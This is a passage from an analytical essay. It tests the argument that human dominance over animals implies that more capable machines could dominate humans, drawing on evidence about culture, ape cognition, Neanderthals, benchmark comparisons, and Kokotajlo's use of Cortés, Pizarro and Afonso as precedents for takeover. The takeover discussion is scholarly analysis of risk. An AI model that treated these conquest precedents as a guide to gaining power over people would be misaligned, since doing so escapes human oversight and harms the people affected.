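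People can also benefit from customs they do not understand. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid several kinds of fish that may contain toxins, but they disagree about the reason. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that even amounts too small to taste can do serious harm over time. A clever cook who trusted her own reasoning over tradition might process manioc only lightly to save hours of work, find that it tasted fine and made nobody ill that week, and slowly poison her family.

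However, these examples come from small societies and cover only some of the ways humans became powerful. The scientists who developed artificial fertiliser and the atomic bomb inherited a great deal of knowledge, but they also reasoned about causes in the way Pinker describes, rather than just copying a successful neighbour's habits without understanding them. Most of the present imbalance between humans and wild mammals has arisen since 1850, a period when this kind of reasoning became increasingly important.

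### Comparing children with apes

Researchers have to compare species to find out what human minds contribute. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but not read, so they had absorbed less culture than older people. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Some tasks concerned objects, such as following a hidden reward as cups moved around, and others concerned people, such as understanding a gesture or learning a trick by watching someone do it.

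If humans were simply more intelligent in general, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. On the physical tasks they only equalled the chimpanzees:

| Percentage of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
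| Learning a solution by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to acquire most of their other abilities. They also mention that humans might instead have a general talent for reasoning about hidden causes, including other people's intentions. The children did better than the apes at several physical tasks that involved hidden causes, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the reward. This explanation would be closer to Pinker's view.

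The experiment also leaves out human adults. It compared toddlers, whose brains still had years of growth ahead, with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average. Human adults reason about objects far better than any chimpanzee does, but we cannot tell from these results how much of their advantage comes from schooling and how much from the brain maturing.

Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, and his colleagues have compared human culture to a ratchet. People copy well enough to keep each improvement, so the next person can add to it instead of starting again. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested this by giving animals and children a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning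 a dial gave access to the best. The animals got carrot, then apple, then grapes, while the children got larger and more attractive stickers at each stage.

The team gave the box to eight groups of children aged three and four, 35 in all, and 15 of them reached the third stage within two and a half hours. In four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, one reached it in 30 hours. No capuchin monkey did so in 53 hours. Four more groups of chimpanzees each included a female trained to open the box, but this did not help the others much.

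The children treated the box as a shared activity. The team counted 23 times when one child told another what to do and 215 times when a child gave away a sticker. The chimpanzees and capuchins never taught one another in this way or volunteered food. All 15 children who reached the third stage had received instruction or gifts or had mostly copied others. Seven of the eight who solved nothing had received neither instruction nor gifts and had not mostly copied others.

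Dean and colleagues took this as evidence that teaching, imitation and generosity make cumulative culture possible, but they had not tested children on their own. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, a team that included Dean, tested children alone in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020) and found that a child could reach the third stage. This supports the case for the individual brain, because a lone child could do what almost no chimpanzee had managed in a group. But three-year-olds have often come across buttons and dials before, so even a child who works alone has help from culture.

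In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the psychologist Victoria Horner also questioned whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for sweets. The question is fair because giving away a sticker is a smaller sacrifice than giving away food.

### Animals that learn what they cannot invent

Two teams published evidence on the same day in March 2024 that humans are not the only species that can learn from others what they could not work out for themselves. Many researchers had thought for years that only humans could do this.

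van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave a kind of vending machine to 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in a hole and push the drawer back. In three months none of them worked it out, though they were keen enough to break the lid off and eat the peanuts. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups. Fourteen others learned the method, each after seeing it work at least nine times. It was still hard for them. One chimpanzee, Renate, saw it work 406 times and never learned.

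Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found something similar in an animal with a tiny brain. To reach sugar in a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. Three colonies had 36 to 72 hours with the boxes, and no bee opened one. But when 15 untrained bees each foraged alongside a trained bee for at most 13 hours, five of them learned to open the box.

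Humans are therefore not the only animals that can learn from others what they cannot invent themselves. In both experiments, however, humans had invented the method and trained the first animal. The bees were so unwilling to push the blue tab that the researchers had to put a temporary reward under it. In the wild, without a trainer, the other animals would have had nothing to copy. The animals also learned one method and did not build on it.

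Wild chimpanzees may sometimes build on earlier methods. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the primatologist Christophe Boesch's argument that some local techniques, such as those for getting honey out of underground nests, look like simpler ones with additions. Nobody saw the additions happen, so he has to infer the history from the techniques themselves.

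The anthropologist Thomas Morgan and the biologist Marcus Feldman proposed in 2024 that human culture is unusual because it is open-ended, not because it accumulates. On their account, an animal tradition may improve for a while but soon runs out of possible improvements, whereas people keep finding new things to do. They suggest this is because humans can hold long sequences of steps in mind, with smaller goals inside larger ones. Making a harpoon includes making the line, which includes preparing the sinew. If they are right, the open-endedness of human culture depends on a special feature of human thought.

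### Do larger groups have better tools?

If dominance comes from pooled knowledge, larger groups should have more and better technology, because they have more inventors and are less likely to lose a skill. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in 2010 by counting the kinds of tools that ten island societies in Oceania had used to get food from the sea. The smallest society, Malekula in what is now Vanuatu, had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tools, while Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Larger populations also tended to have more complicated tools. But ten societies are a small sample, and there were exceptions. Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43 kinds of tools, while the Trobriand Islands had about 8,000 people and only 19.

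Later studies have given mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* finds that population size accounts for 27 per cent of the variation in how many tools 40 small societies of farmers and herders had. But *Tool use as adaptation* finds that among hunter-gatherers in North America, the risk of running out of food was a better predictor than population size. People who might starve if a hunt failed seem to have made more specialised equipment, even when there were few of them.

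Laboratory work has not settled the question. In an experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, volunteers made paper planes after seeing planes by earlier participants. The planes flew further over the generations when each volunteer learned from one predecessor, but not when volunteers learned from two or four, perhaps because they had too much to remember. The paper also questions a standard example, the supposed decline of technology in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia. Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools but kept making canoes, which are more complicated.

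The mathematical models are also inconclusive. When *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) replaced the usual definition of a complex technology with one from the economist Herbert Simon, population size mattered much less. It is probably only one of several influences. This barely weakens the broader cultural view, since the Franklin expedition starved because it lacked particular knowledge, whatever the size of the group.

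### Vinding's case against the comparison with chimpanzees

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) uses the cultural view to attack the argument from human dominance to machine dominance. He argues that two differences between humans and chimpanzees are steps from zero to one. Humans use symbolic language and build on their ancestors' technology, and chimpanzees do neither. In his view, a species can take such a step only once. Machines might predict the movements of the planets a little more accurately than astronomers do, but they cannot repeat the step from no physics to physics.

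Vinding adds that most of this progress happened between early humans and modern ones, long after the split from chimpanzees. He therefore attributes it to many brains exchanging ideas and building things, and he thinks people who credit better individual brains will expect too much from a better brain in one machine. In particular, he thinks it unlikely that a single AI system could suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world.

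He also denies that advanced machines would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. He quotes Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish don't understand people mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all. Humans can, so they could understand a good deal about minds much more capable than their own. The writer Ramez Naam makes the same point about a computer built around a star, arguing that physics would still limit how much it could compute and how fast it could send messages to another star.

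Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. (The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that human power comes more from technology than from intelligence.) Vinding thinks writers on AI overlook this because they use "intelligence" to mean both mental ability and the ability to achieve goals in general. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects that by the broader definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power depended on a party, an army and a secret police, and a cleverer man without them would have had much less.

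Vinding gives good reasons to doubt that one machine would become dominant merely by thinking better than any individual human. His zero-to-one argument is less convincing, because one side can dominate another without such a difference. Soldiers with spears have language and technology, and they may understand well what a machine gun does, but they will still lose to soldiers with machine guns. Understanding something in outline also does not give people control over it. Biologists know a great deal about malaria, but nobody has eradicated it.

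The thought experiment about IQ has a similar weakness. It shows that better minds would not change the world overnight, but people with an IQ of 200 would presumably have better cars and power stations after fifty years. Vinding replies that many machines already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the efficiency that physics allows, so there is limited room to improve them. That may be true of engines, but it is less obviously true of medicine, weapons or persuasion, which matter more for dominance.

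### Culture needs minds that can use it

The simplest reply to Vinding is that culture depends on cognitive abilities. The apes in Herrmann's study had grown up in close contact with human caregivers and were surrounded by human culture, but they could not make much use of it. The skills that set the children apart, such as learning by watching and working out what someone intends, are cognitive abilities by any ordinary definition.

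An animal that cannot give up a method that already works will not benefit much from a neighbour's better one, even if it can imitate. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) taught some children an inefficient way to open a puzzle box and then showed them a better one. Most of the children switched, whereas chimpanzees in earlier experiments had tended to keep the method they knew.

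A group also needs members who know something worth copying. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) describes a computer model in which social learning took hold only among agents with a moderate amount of information. Agents with very little could not learn reliably from each other because their neighbours' behaviour was too poor a guide, and agents with plenty did not need to. Humans seem to be an exception, since they are very capable and still learn most of what they know from other people. The result for agents with little information is more informative here because it suggests why an animal may need a certain level of individual ability before culture can start.

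Culture may in turn have improved the human mind. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that early humans first changed how they lived, by sharing work and moving between camps that included many unrelated people. In those conditions, people who were good at teaching and learning did better, so these abilities evolved further. On this account, human cognition is both a cause of culture and partly a result of it. Premise 2 can still be true, because an ability that evolved in response to culture can also be the reason culture later became so powerful.

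### Machines that start with human culture

The cultural view may also give less protection against machines than Vinding suggests. If human dominance depended on some peculiarity of the living brain, engineers would have to reproduce it before machines could become dominant in the same way. If it depends on accumulated knowledge, a machine could acquire much of that knowledge by reading. Language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, so they do not have to discover physics or invent farming.

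Software also has an advantage in passing on what it learns. Humans have to teach each generation from the beginning. Pinker cites figures showing that men in hunter-gatherer societies eat more than they produce until 18 and peak as hunters at 32. Copying a trained program takes only as long as copying a file, and the copy has every skill of the original. An epidemic that killed a group's older members could not erase their knowledge if others had exact copies of it. Ngo lists copying and cultural learning among the ways AGIs could surpass humans.

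This advantage has limits. Writing leaves out much of what people know, including skills they can demonstrate but not explain. The Polar Inuit could presumably have described a kayak, but they could not build one. Copying also has a drawback, because cultural progress depends on differences between people. An Inuit hunter could combine one man's bow with another's way of plaiting sinew only because the two men had done things differently. A million identical programs may all make the same mistake, and none can learn from another unless they have had different experiences. Developers could reduce this problem by training varied systems or giving the copies different tasks.

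Access to human culture would not by itself put machines ahead, because humans have it too. People can read the texts that a machine learned from, and any discoveries that machines publish in a form people can follow. To get ahead, machines would need to use this shared knowledge better, add to it faster, or withhold some of their discoveries. They might do so, but we cannot infer whether they will from what happened to gorillas, because gorillas never had a share in human knowledge.

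### Which version of premise 2 the evidence supports

Neither individual intelligence nor shared culture is enough to explain human dominance. Each human is cleverer than a gorilla, but that does not explain why Franklin's men starved, or why people with minds much like ours lived for perhaps 200,000 years without dominating much of the world. Intelligence still matters, because apes that grow up among people, surrounded by human culture, do not develop human intelligence.

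The best-supported version of premise 2 is that humans dominate because their cognitive abilities allow large groups to build up knowledge and technology over generations. The most distinctive of these abilities are probably learning from others, communicating and cooperating, but reasoning about causes also matters. It makes little sense to ask what percentage of human power comes from minds and what percentage from culture, because almost none of that power would remain if either were missing.

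Bostrom's premise still holds in this form, because he credited human brains with social organisation and accumulated technology as well as ingenuity, but the comparison with machines changes. A machine that reasons better than any person, but works alone and adds little to what people already know, would lack most of what made humans dominant. The closer parallel to early humans would be a large population of machines that learned from one another and built up useful knowledge faster than humanity does, even if none was much cleverer than a clever person.

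## Does greater intelligence usually bring dominance?

Greater intelligence does not usually bring dominance among animals, and it rarely decides who holds power among people. Humans are the only species that clearly came to control others through its cognitive abilities. Premise 3 therefore fails as a general rule about minds. A narrower version may still be true, in which intelligence brings dominance once an agent has enough of it to keep inventing new technology.

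### Clever animals and their neighbours

Supporters of the argument usually compare humans with chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, looks at other animals of different intelligence that live side by side. Chimpanzees share parts of Africa with leopards and lions. They are probably cleverer than either, but the cats often kill them, and chimpanzees do not drive the cats away or reshape the land to suit themselves. The writer, who admits to being no expert, knows of no pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the rest.

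AI Impacts offers the example of elephants, which are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them. This is weaker evidence, because elephants and moths rarely want the same thing. A fair test needs species with conflicting interests, such as chimpanzees and the leopards that prey on them.

Even when animals want the same thing, the cleverer one may gain little. One reader of the LessWrong post points to the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used in 1973 to explain why a stag will often yield to a rival without a fight. Suppose two animals want food worth 4 units, and losing a fight counts as −10. When two animals that always fight meet, each wins half the time and averages −3. A fighter that meets a peaceful animal, which always backs down, gets all 4 units, and two peaceful animals get 2 each. When 40 per cent of the population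 are fighters, both types average 1.2 units, so neither spreads at the other's expense.

In a related game, Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver too stupid to swerve will beat one who foresees the crash and swerves. A clever driver could respond by throwing the steering wheel out of the window first, but cleverness does not guarantee a win.

There is better evidence that intelligence helps animals survive. Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007), in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, compared brain size with the yearly death rates of adults in 303 wild populations, covering 224 species. Larger birds have larger brains, so the team measured each species' brain size relative to the size expected for its body. Species with relatively large brains had lower death rates. According to Harvard University's *Big brains better for birds* (2007),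 about 10 per cent of cockatoos die in an average year, compared with half of all spruce grouse, which weigh about the same. At those rates, an adult cockatoo can expect to live about ten more years and an adult grouse about two.

*Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias and Podlaszczuk, 2017) found a link between relative brain size and lifespan across 384 species, even after allowing for clutch size and incubation time. The study allowed for these because birds that breed slowly might have both large brains and long lives for other reasons, so brains may not be the cause. Experimental results are less clear. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, researchers exposed guppies bred for large or small brains to predators. Large-brained females survived 13.5 per cent longer than small-brained females, but large-brained males did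 no better than small-brained males.

None of this amounts to dominance. Cockatoos live longer than grouse, but they don't control what happens to grouse. The Harvard article calls the benefit of a big brain obvious when a large-brained hawk catches a small-brained pigeon, but the hawk also has talons, so its success can't be credited to its brain alone.

### Does intelligence last?

Klotz doubts that intelligence even helps a species survive in the long run. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about three-quarters of species died out. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped, and brains grew mainly afterwards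 in mammals, as mammals spread into habitats the dinosaurs had left empty.

He also cites a 2016 study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, who found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Parrots show a similar pattern. According to *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots*, species with relatively large brains live longer, and long-lived species are more likely to be threatened. Humans already dominate the world these animals live in and cause most of the danger, so the results fit the comparison with gorillas quite well. Large-brained species are cleverer than most animals, but this has not protected them from humans.

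Klotz's most original claim, which he calls the existential risk paradox, is that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that creates threats to the species that has it, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In his view, any powerful general problem-solver can change the world in ways it cannot fully predict, so even an AI with the right goals could be dangerous. He accepts that an intelligent species might also prevent its own extinction, for example by deflecting an asteroid, and calls this the most compelling objection. But he replies that no species has yet shown it can save itself, and that humans seem to create threats faster than they learn to control them.

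Like the argument he criticises, that claim rests only on humans, who have not died out. He also concedes that his comparison suffers from survivorship bias, since the lineages we can still see are the ones that lasted.

How long a species lasts is a fair way to compare evolutionary strategies, but it does not measure control. Horseshoe crabs outlasted the dinosaurs, yet drug companies now use their blood to test medicines for contamination, and the crabs cannot prevent it. Mass extinctions are not a test of control either, because an asteroid has no interests and does not compete with anyone. If Klotz is right about the paradox, an intelligent species may dominate only briefly, but this would not help the species it dominates, since the mammoths, for example, would not return if humans died out.

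### The Neanderthals

The closest comparison to humans meeting a rival intelligence is their encounter with the Neanderthals, who had lived in Eurasia for up to 400,000 years. Modern humans spread across the region by about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals disappeared roughly 5,000 years later. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average brain volume of 1,415 millilitres for 25 adult Neanderthals, slightly more than the modern average.

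For a long time, many researchers thought modern humans outlasted Neanderthals because they were cleverer. *Living on the edge*, a 2019 paper, describes competition with modern humans as the most commonly accepted explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction, with better tools, minds and social networks among the proposed advantages. Much of the case for better minds came from the shape of Neanderthal skulls. In a 2018 study, researchers inferred that Neanderthals had a smaller cerebellum, a part of the brain that contributes to language and memory.

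Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, compared such differences with those among living people, using brain scans of 100 Han Chinese people and 100 Americans of European ancestry. In nine of 13 brain regions, these two groups differed more from each other than Neanderthals reportedly did from the modern humans of their time. The team calculated that the Neanderthal differences would predict a cognitive gap of at most 0.14 standard deviations, or about two IQ points. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen modern human would outscore a randomly chosen Neanderthal about 54 per cent of the time.

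The size of a brain region is a poor guide to ability, however, so similar sizes do not rule out a larger difference in how the brains worked. Naomichi Ogihara, a co-author of the 2018 study, also argues in Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* that a small average difference could matter over many generations. A simple calculation supports him. If a slight advantage let one of two equal populations grow 1 per cent more than the other in each generation, it would be about seven times as large as the other after 200 generations, or 5,000 years. But this assumes that the advantage affected growth. According to Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*, Schoenemann's team doubts that such small differences contributed much to the Neanderthals' disappearance, because it happened fairly quickly.

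Archaeology gives little support to the idea of a large gap in ability between Neanderthals and modern humans. In *Neandertal Demise* (2014), Villa and Roebroeks concluded that what the two groups left behind was not different enough to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance by inferior technology or thinking.

Many researchers now favour small population size as the explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) modelled three dangers for small populations: inbreeding, difficulty finding mates, and runs of bad luck that leave too few births. They found that these dangers might have been enough to end the Neanderthals even if Neanderthals had been as capable as modern humans and had never competed with them.

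Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 respondents, mostly researchers in the field, to rate how much each possible cause contributed, from 0 to 6:

| Possible cause | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Small population | 4.44 |
| Climate | 3.20 |
| Modern humans' social advantages | 3.19 |
| Inbreeding | 3.12 |
| Modern humans' technological advantages | 2.60 |
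| Modern humans' cognitive advantages | 2.19 |
| Modern humans' bodily advantages | 1.51 |

The ratings are opinions, and the respondents disagreed widely about cognition. Small populations also explain why Neanderthals were vulnerable better than when they vanished, since Neanderthals had survived many earlier changes of climate. The Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *Late Neanderthals in Europe originated from a single population* reports that their numbers fell drastically between 45,000 and 42,000 years ago, when modern humans were spreading through Europe. In the computer model described in *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026), climate rarely drove the Neanderthals extinct unless the incoming population of modern humans grew large. Contact among Neanderthal groups seems to have helped them survive environmental changes, according to research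 led by the University of Cantabria and reported in ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026).

Neanderthals may also have disappeared partly through interbreeding with modern humans. People outside Africa inherit about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* shows how repeated small immigrations could have absorbed them without modern humans outfighting or outwitting them. If modern humans replaced 5 per cent of a Neanderthal group's gene pool in each generation, less than 5 per cent of the group's ancestry would be Neanderthal after 60 generations, or about 1,500 years.

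Recent DNA evidence does not fit this simple picture. ECOticias' *Max Planck scientists read DNA from 27 late Neanderthals* (2026) reports that the Neanderthals, from Belgium and France, had no recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry. Interbreeding may have passed genes mostly from Neanderthals to *Homo sapiens*. In Science Focus' *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer suggests that Neanderthal groups were losing fertile members to *Homo sapiens* groups, which would have shrunk the Neanderthal population without leaving modern human DNA in it.

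The evidence now suggests that modern humans had larger and better-connected populations than the Neanderthals, and perhaps only a slight mental advantage or none. The Neanderthals' disappearance therefore gives premise 3 little support, although Bostrom's talk treated it as a defeat by a cleverer adversary. It is not reassuring either, because it suggests that a people can disappear without meeting anyone much cleverer than themselves.

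### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Even larger differences in power have arisen between human groups with no known difference in native intelligence. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, while the Aztec empire had several million people. He took the emperor hostage, then defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the people of the capital drove him out and killed many of his men. He returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 warriors from peoples who had turned against the Aztecs, and took the city.

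Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed and captured him and gave orders through him.

The geographer Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), explains such conquests by geography. Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could farm, so it developed dense populations earlier, and these produced better weapons and more infectious diseases. Diamond explicitly rejects the idea that Europeans were more intelligent. If he is right, one group can dominate another without being more intelligent. That is consistent with premise 3, the claim that greater cognitive ability would bring dominance, because other advantages might bring it too.

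In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors needed more than technology. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He thinks the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, for example, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

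His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannon than he did. Afonso had better ships, and like the other two he relied on local allies.

Some readers objected that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox spread through Mexico only after Cortés had fled the capital, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. He accepts that disease mattered more later, when it left fewer people to resist European settlers. He said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that reading several histories had not changed his overall opinion.

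Kokotajlo's explanation partly supports premise 3. Strategy and diplomacy are cognitive abilities even when people learn them, and whether a machine's skill was innate or learned would make no difference to its opponents. His cases suggest that someone with a modest advantage in technology and skill can overcome an enormous disadvantage in numbers, at least if they can find allies.

Kokotajlo's cases do not show how often such conquests succeed. He denies that he cherry-picked them. He knew only about Cortés and Pizarro when he began, predicted that there would be a third such conqueror, and then found Afonso. But a search for successes leaves out failures such as that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés. Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico.

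### Why the cleverest people seldom rule

Within a society, intelligence helps people succeed. Klotz cites evidence that it is among the strongest predictors of income and occupational status. But the people at the very top are rarely the most intelligent, and, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun points out, leaders often employ people more intelligent than they are.

Kasparov, the former chess champion, tried to run for president of Russia in 2007. He had to give up because his supporters could not rent a hall for the nominating meeting that the law required. His ability to plan many moves ahead did not help him against people who controlled the halls. Albert Einstein did not want political office, and he turned down Israel's offer of its largely ceremonial presidency in 1952.

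These cases show that intelligence can fail to bring power when others control the institutions, or when the intelligent person wants something else. They are weaker evidence about machines far more capable than people, because people differ much less in intelligence from one another than from chimpanzees, and other factors can outweigh a small advantage more easily than a large one.

### The threshold reply

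Defenders of premise 3 can explain the animal cases by saying that intelligence matters much more above a certain threshold. Below it, intelligence is one advantage among many, and a leopard's teeth and speed may count for more. An agent above the threshold can invent substitutes for the advantages it lacks, such as spears for teeth, and keep improving them. On this view, chimpanzees, elephants and cockatoos are all below the threshold, so their failure to dominate other animals does not count against the rule.

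The LessWrong post similarly suggests that there is "a qualitative difference between humans and other animals", and that animals on the smarter side of the divide win. Readers proposed several places to draw the line, including the invention of weapons, food storage, and the ability to pass on large amounts of knowledge. The reader who chose weapons pointed out that the answer depends on the environment. In a world without metal, where animals had much deadlier natural weapons, a human-sized brain might not be worth the energy it uses.

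Most of the growth in human power came without any known improvement in the brain, so a threshold in individual brainpower alone doesn't fit human history well. The threshold is more likely the point at which a group can keep building on its technology, which takes cumulative culture as well as capable minds.

Drawing the line there answers the leopard counterexample to premise 3, but Vinding objects that such a step can happen only once. A machine that crossed the threshold would join humans above it, so its relationship to humans would differ from that of humans to gorillas. Predicting that machines would dominate requires either a second threshold that humans have not crossed or a reason to think that further intelligence continues to bring more power.

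Nobody knows whether there is a second threshold. The post calls it "a genuinely open question" and sees no good reason to be 90 per cent confident that there is one. AI Impacts adds that we don't know which cognitive abilities matter for dominance. Calculators, for example, are better at sums than any human, but that doesn't make them dominant.

The second possibility has more support, because agents above the threshold can still differ greatly in how fast they improve their technology. If two societies start equal, and one improves its technology by 1 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent, the second will be seven times as advanced after a century. One reader of the post imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else lives normally, and expects to be overwhelmed after a few waking days. A machine that did research much faster than people could put them in that position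 without crossing any new threshold. The gap would be smaller if the slower side could copy the faster side's inventions, and the Spanish conquests suggest that the outcome would also depend on who found allies.

### What one case can support

Human dominance proves that cognitive abilities can give one kind of agent power over others. But one example cannot show how often such abilities bring dominance, how large an advantage an agent needs, or whether a species that already had technology would be dominated too.

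Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula in probability theory, shows how little one case can settle. Suppose someone has no idea how often species that cross the threshold become dominant, and treats every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After seeing s successes in n cases, the chance of success in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

One success in one case gives an estimate of two-thirds. But a more sceptical person might start out as if they had already seen one success in ten cases. Adding the human case makes it two in eleven, so their estimate rises only from 10 to 18 per cent. Both people have the same evidence, and their answers differ mostly because of what they believed beforehand.

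The human case is also a biased sample. Only a fairly intelligent species can ask why it is dominant, so we can infer little from our own existence about how often intelligence evolves. This bias is less of a problem for premise 3, which concerns what intelligence does once it exists, because people could have wondered about their place among the animals even if lions had remained dominant on the savanna.

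Human dominance developed largely separately in the Americas and Eurasia. People reached the Americas at least 15,000 years ago and had almost no contact with Eurasia until 1492, yet in both places they gained power over the large animals, invented farming, and built cities and empires. Human dominance is therefore unlikely to be the result of a single lucky invention. But people in both places had the same kind of mind, and they used it against animals that could not develop technology of their own. The closest case to an encounter between two kinds of mind that could both make sophisticated tools is that of modern humans and Neanderthals, whose mental difference may have been no more than two IQ points.

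## Have machines already passed humans in intelligence?

Premise 4 predicts that machines will exceed humans in cognitive ability. By December 2026, machines had passed ordinary people at most mental work that can be done on a computer. They had also passed the leading experts at solving open problems in mathematics, but not in most of the professions that researchers have tested. They had not yet passed humanity working together, which is the standard that matters most for the comparison with gorillas.

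### Putting machines and people on one scale

Researchers usually use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks soon become too easy. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, came out in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 98 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish the strongest models.

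The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this problem by combining benchmarks. Epoch AI uses 41 of them and works out their relative difficulty from the models that have taken more than one, much as an examiner could compare two exams if enough pupils had sat both. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

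Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50 per cent. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty gets 73 per cent, and one 20 points above it gets 88. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year.

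The index was designed to compare models with one another and includes no people, so we can't tell from a score of 174 whether a model has passed humans. A model may also be much better at some tasks than at others, which a single number doesn't show. The index covers only abilities that someone has managed to turn into a test. Epoch describes the method as "just an early attempt".

Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add people in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). They treated nine groups of humans, from the average person to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. They also replaced the single scale with four, because people find some tests easy that machines find hard, and the reverse. This is how the best models compared with people in late August 2026:

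| Skill | Best models |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | above every human group |
| Long tasks with many steps | about level with a skilled generalist |
| Abstract puzzles | probably above the average person, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | unknown, because nobody had tested recent models |

The first result is less impressive than it looks. Every model since 2023 has beaten the human groups on that scale, but nobody thinks the 2023 models were better at science than human scientists. The tests mostly measure recall of facts from across a whole field. On one chemistry test, experts in the subject scored 43 per cent and the best model scored 81 per cent.

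The other comparisons are rough. Only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test and test-taker have a score, and four of the researchers' ten runs placed the human groups differently. The result for puzzles may also be out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from the same family as the puzzles on that scale.

### Ordinary people

Most adults cannot write a computer program, translate a contract into Japanese or explain how a kidney works, but a current AI model can do all three in a few minutes. An ordinary person is a low standard of comparison in most subjects, because each person has studied only a few.

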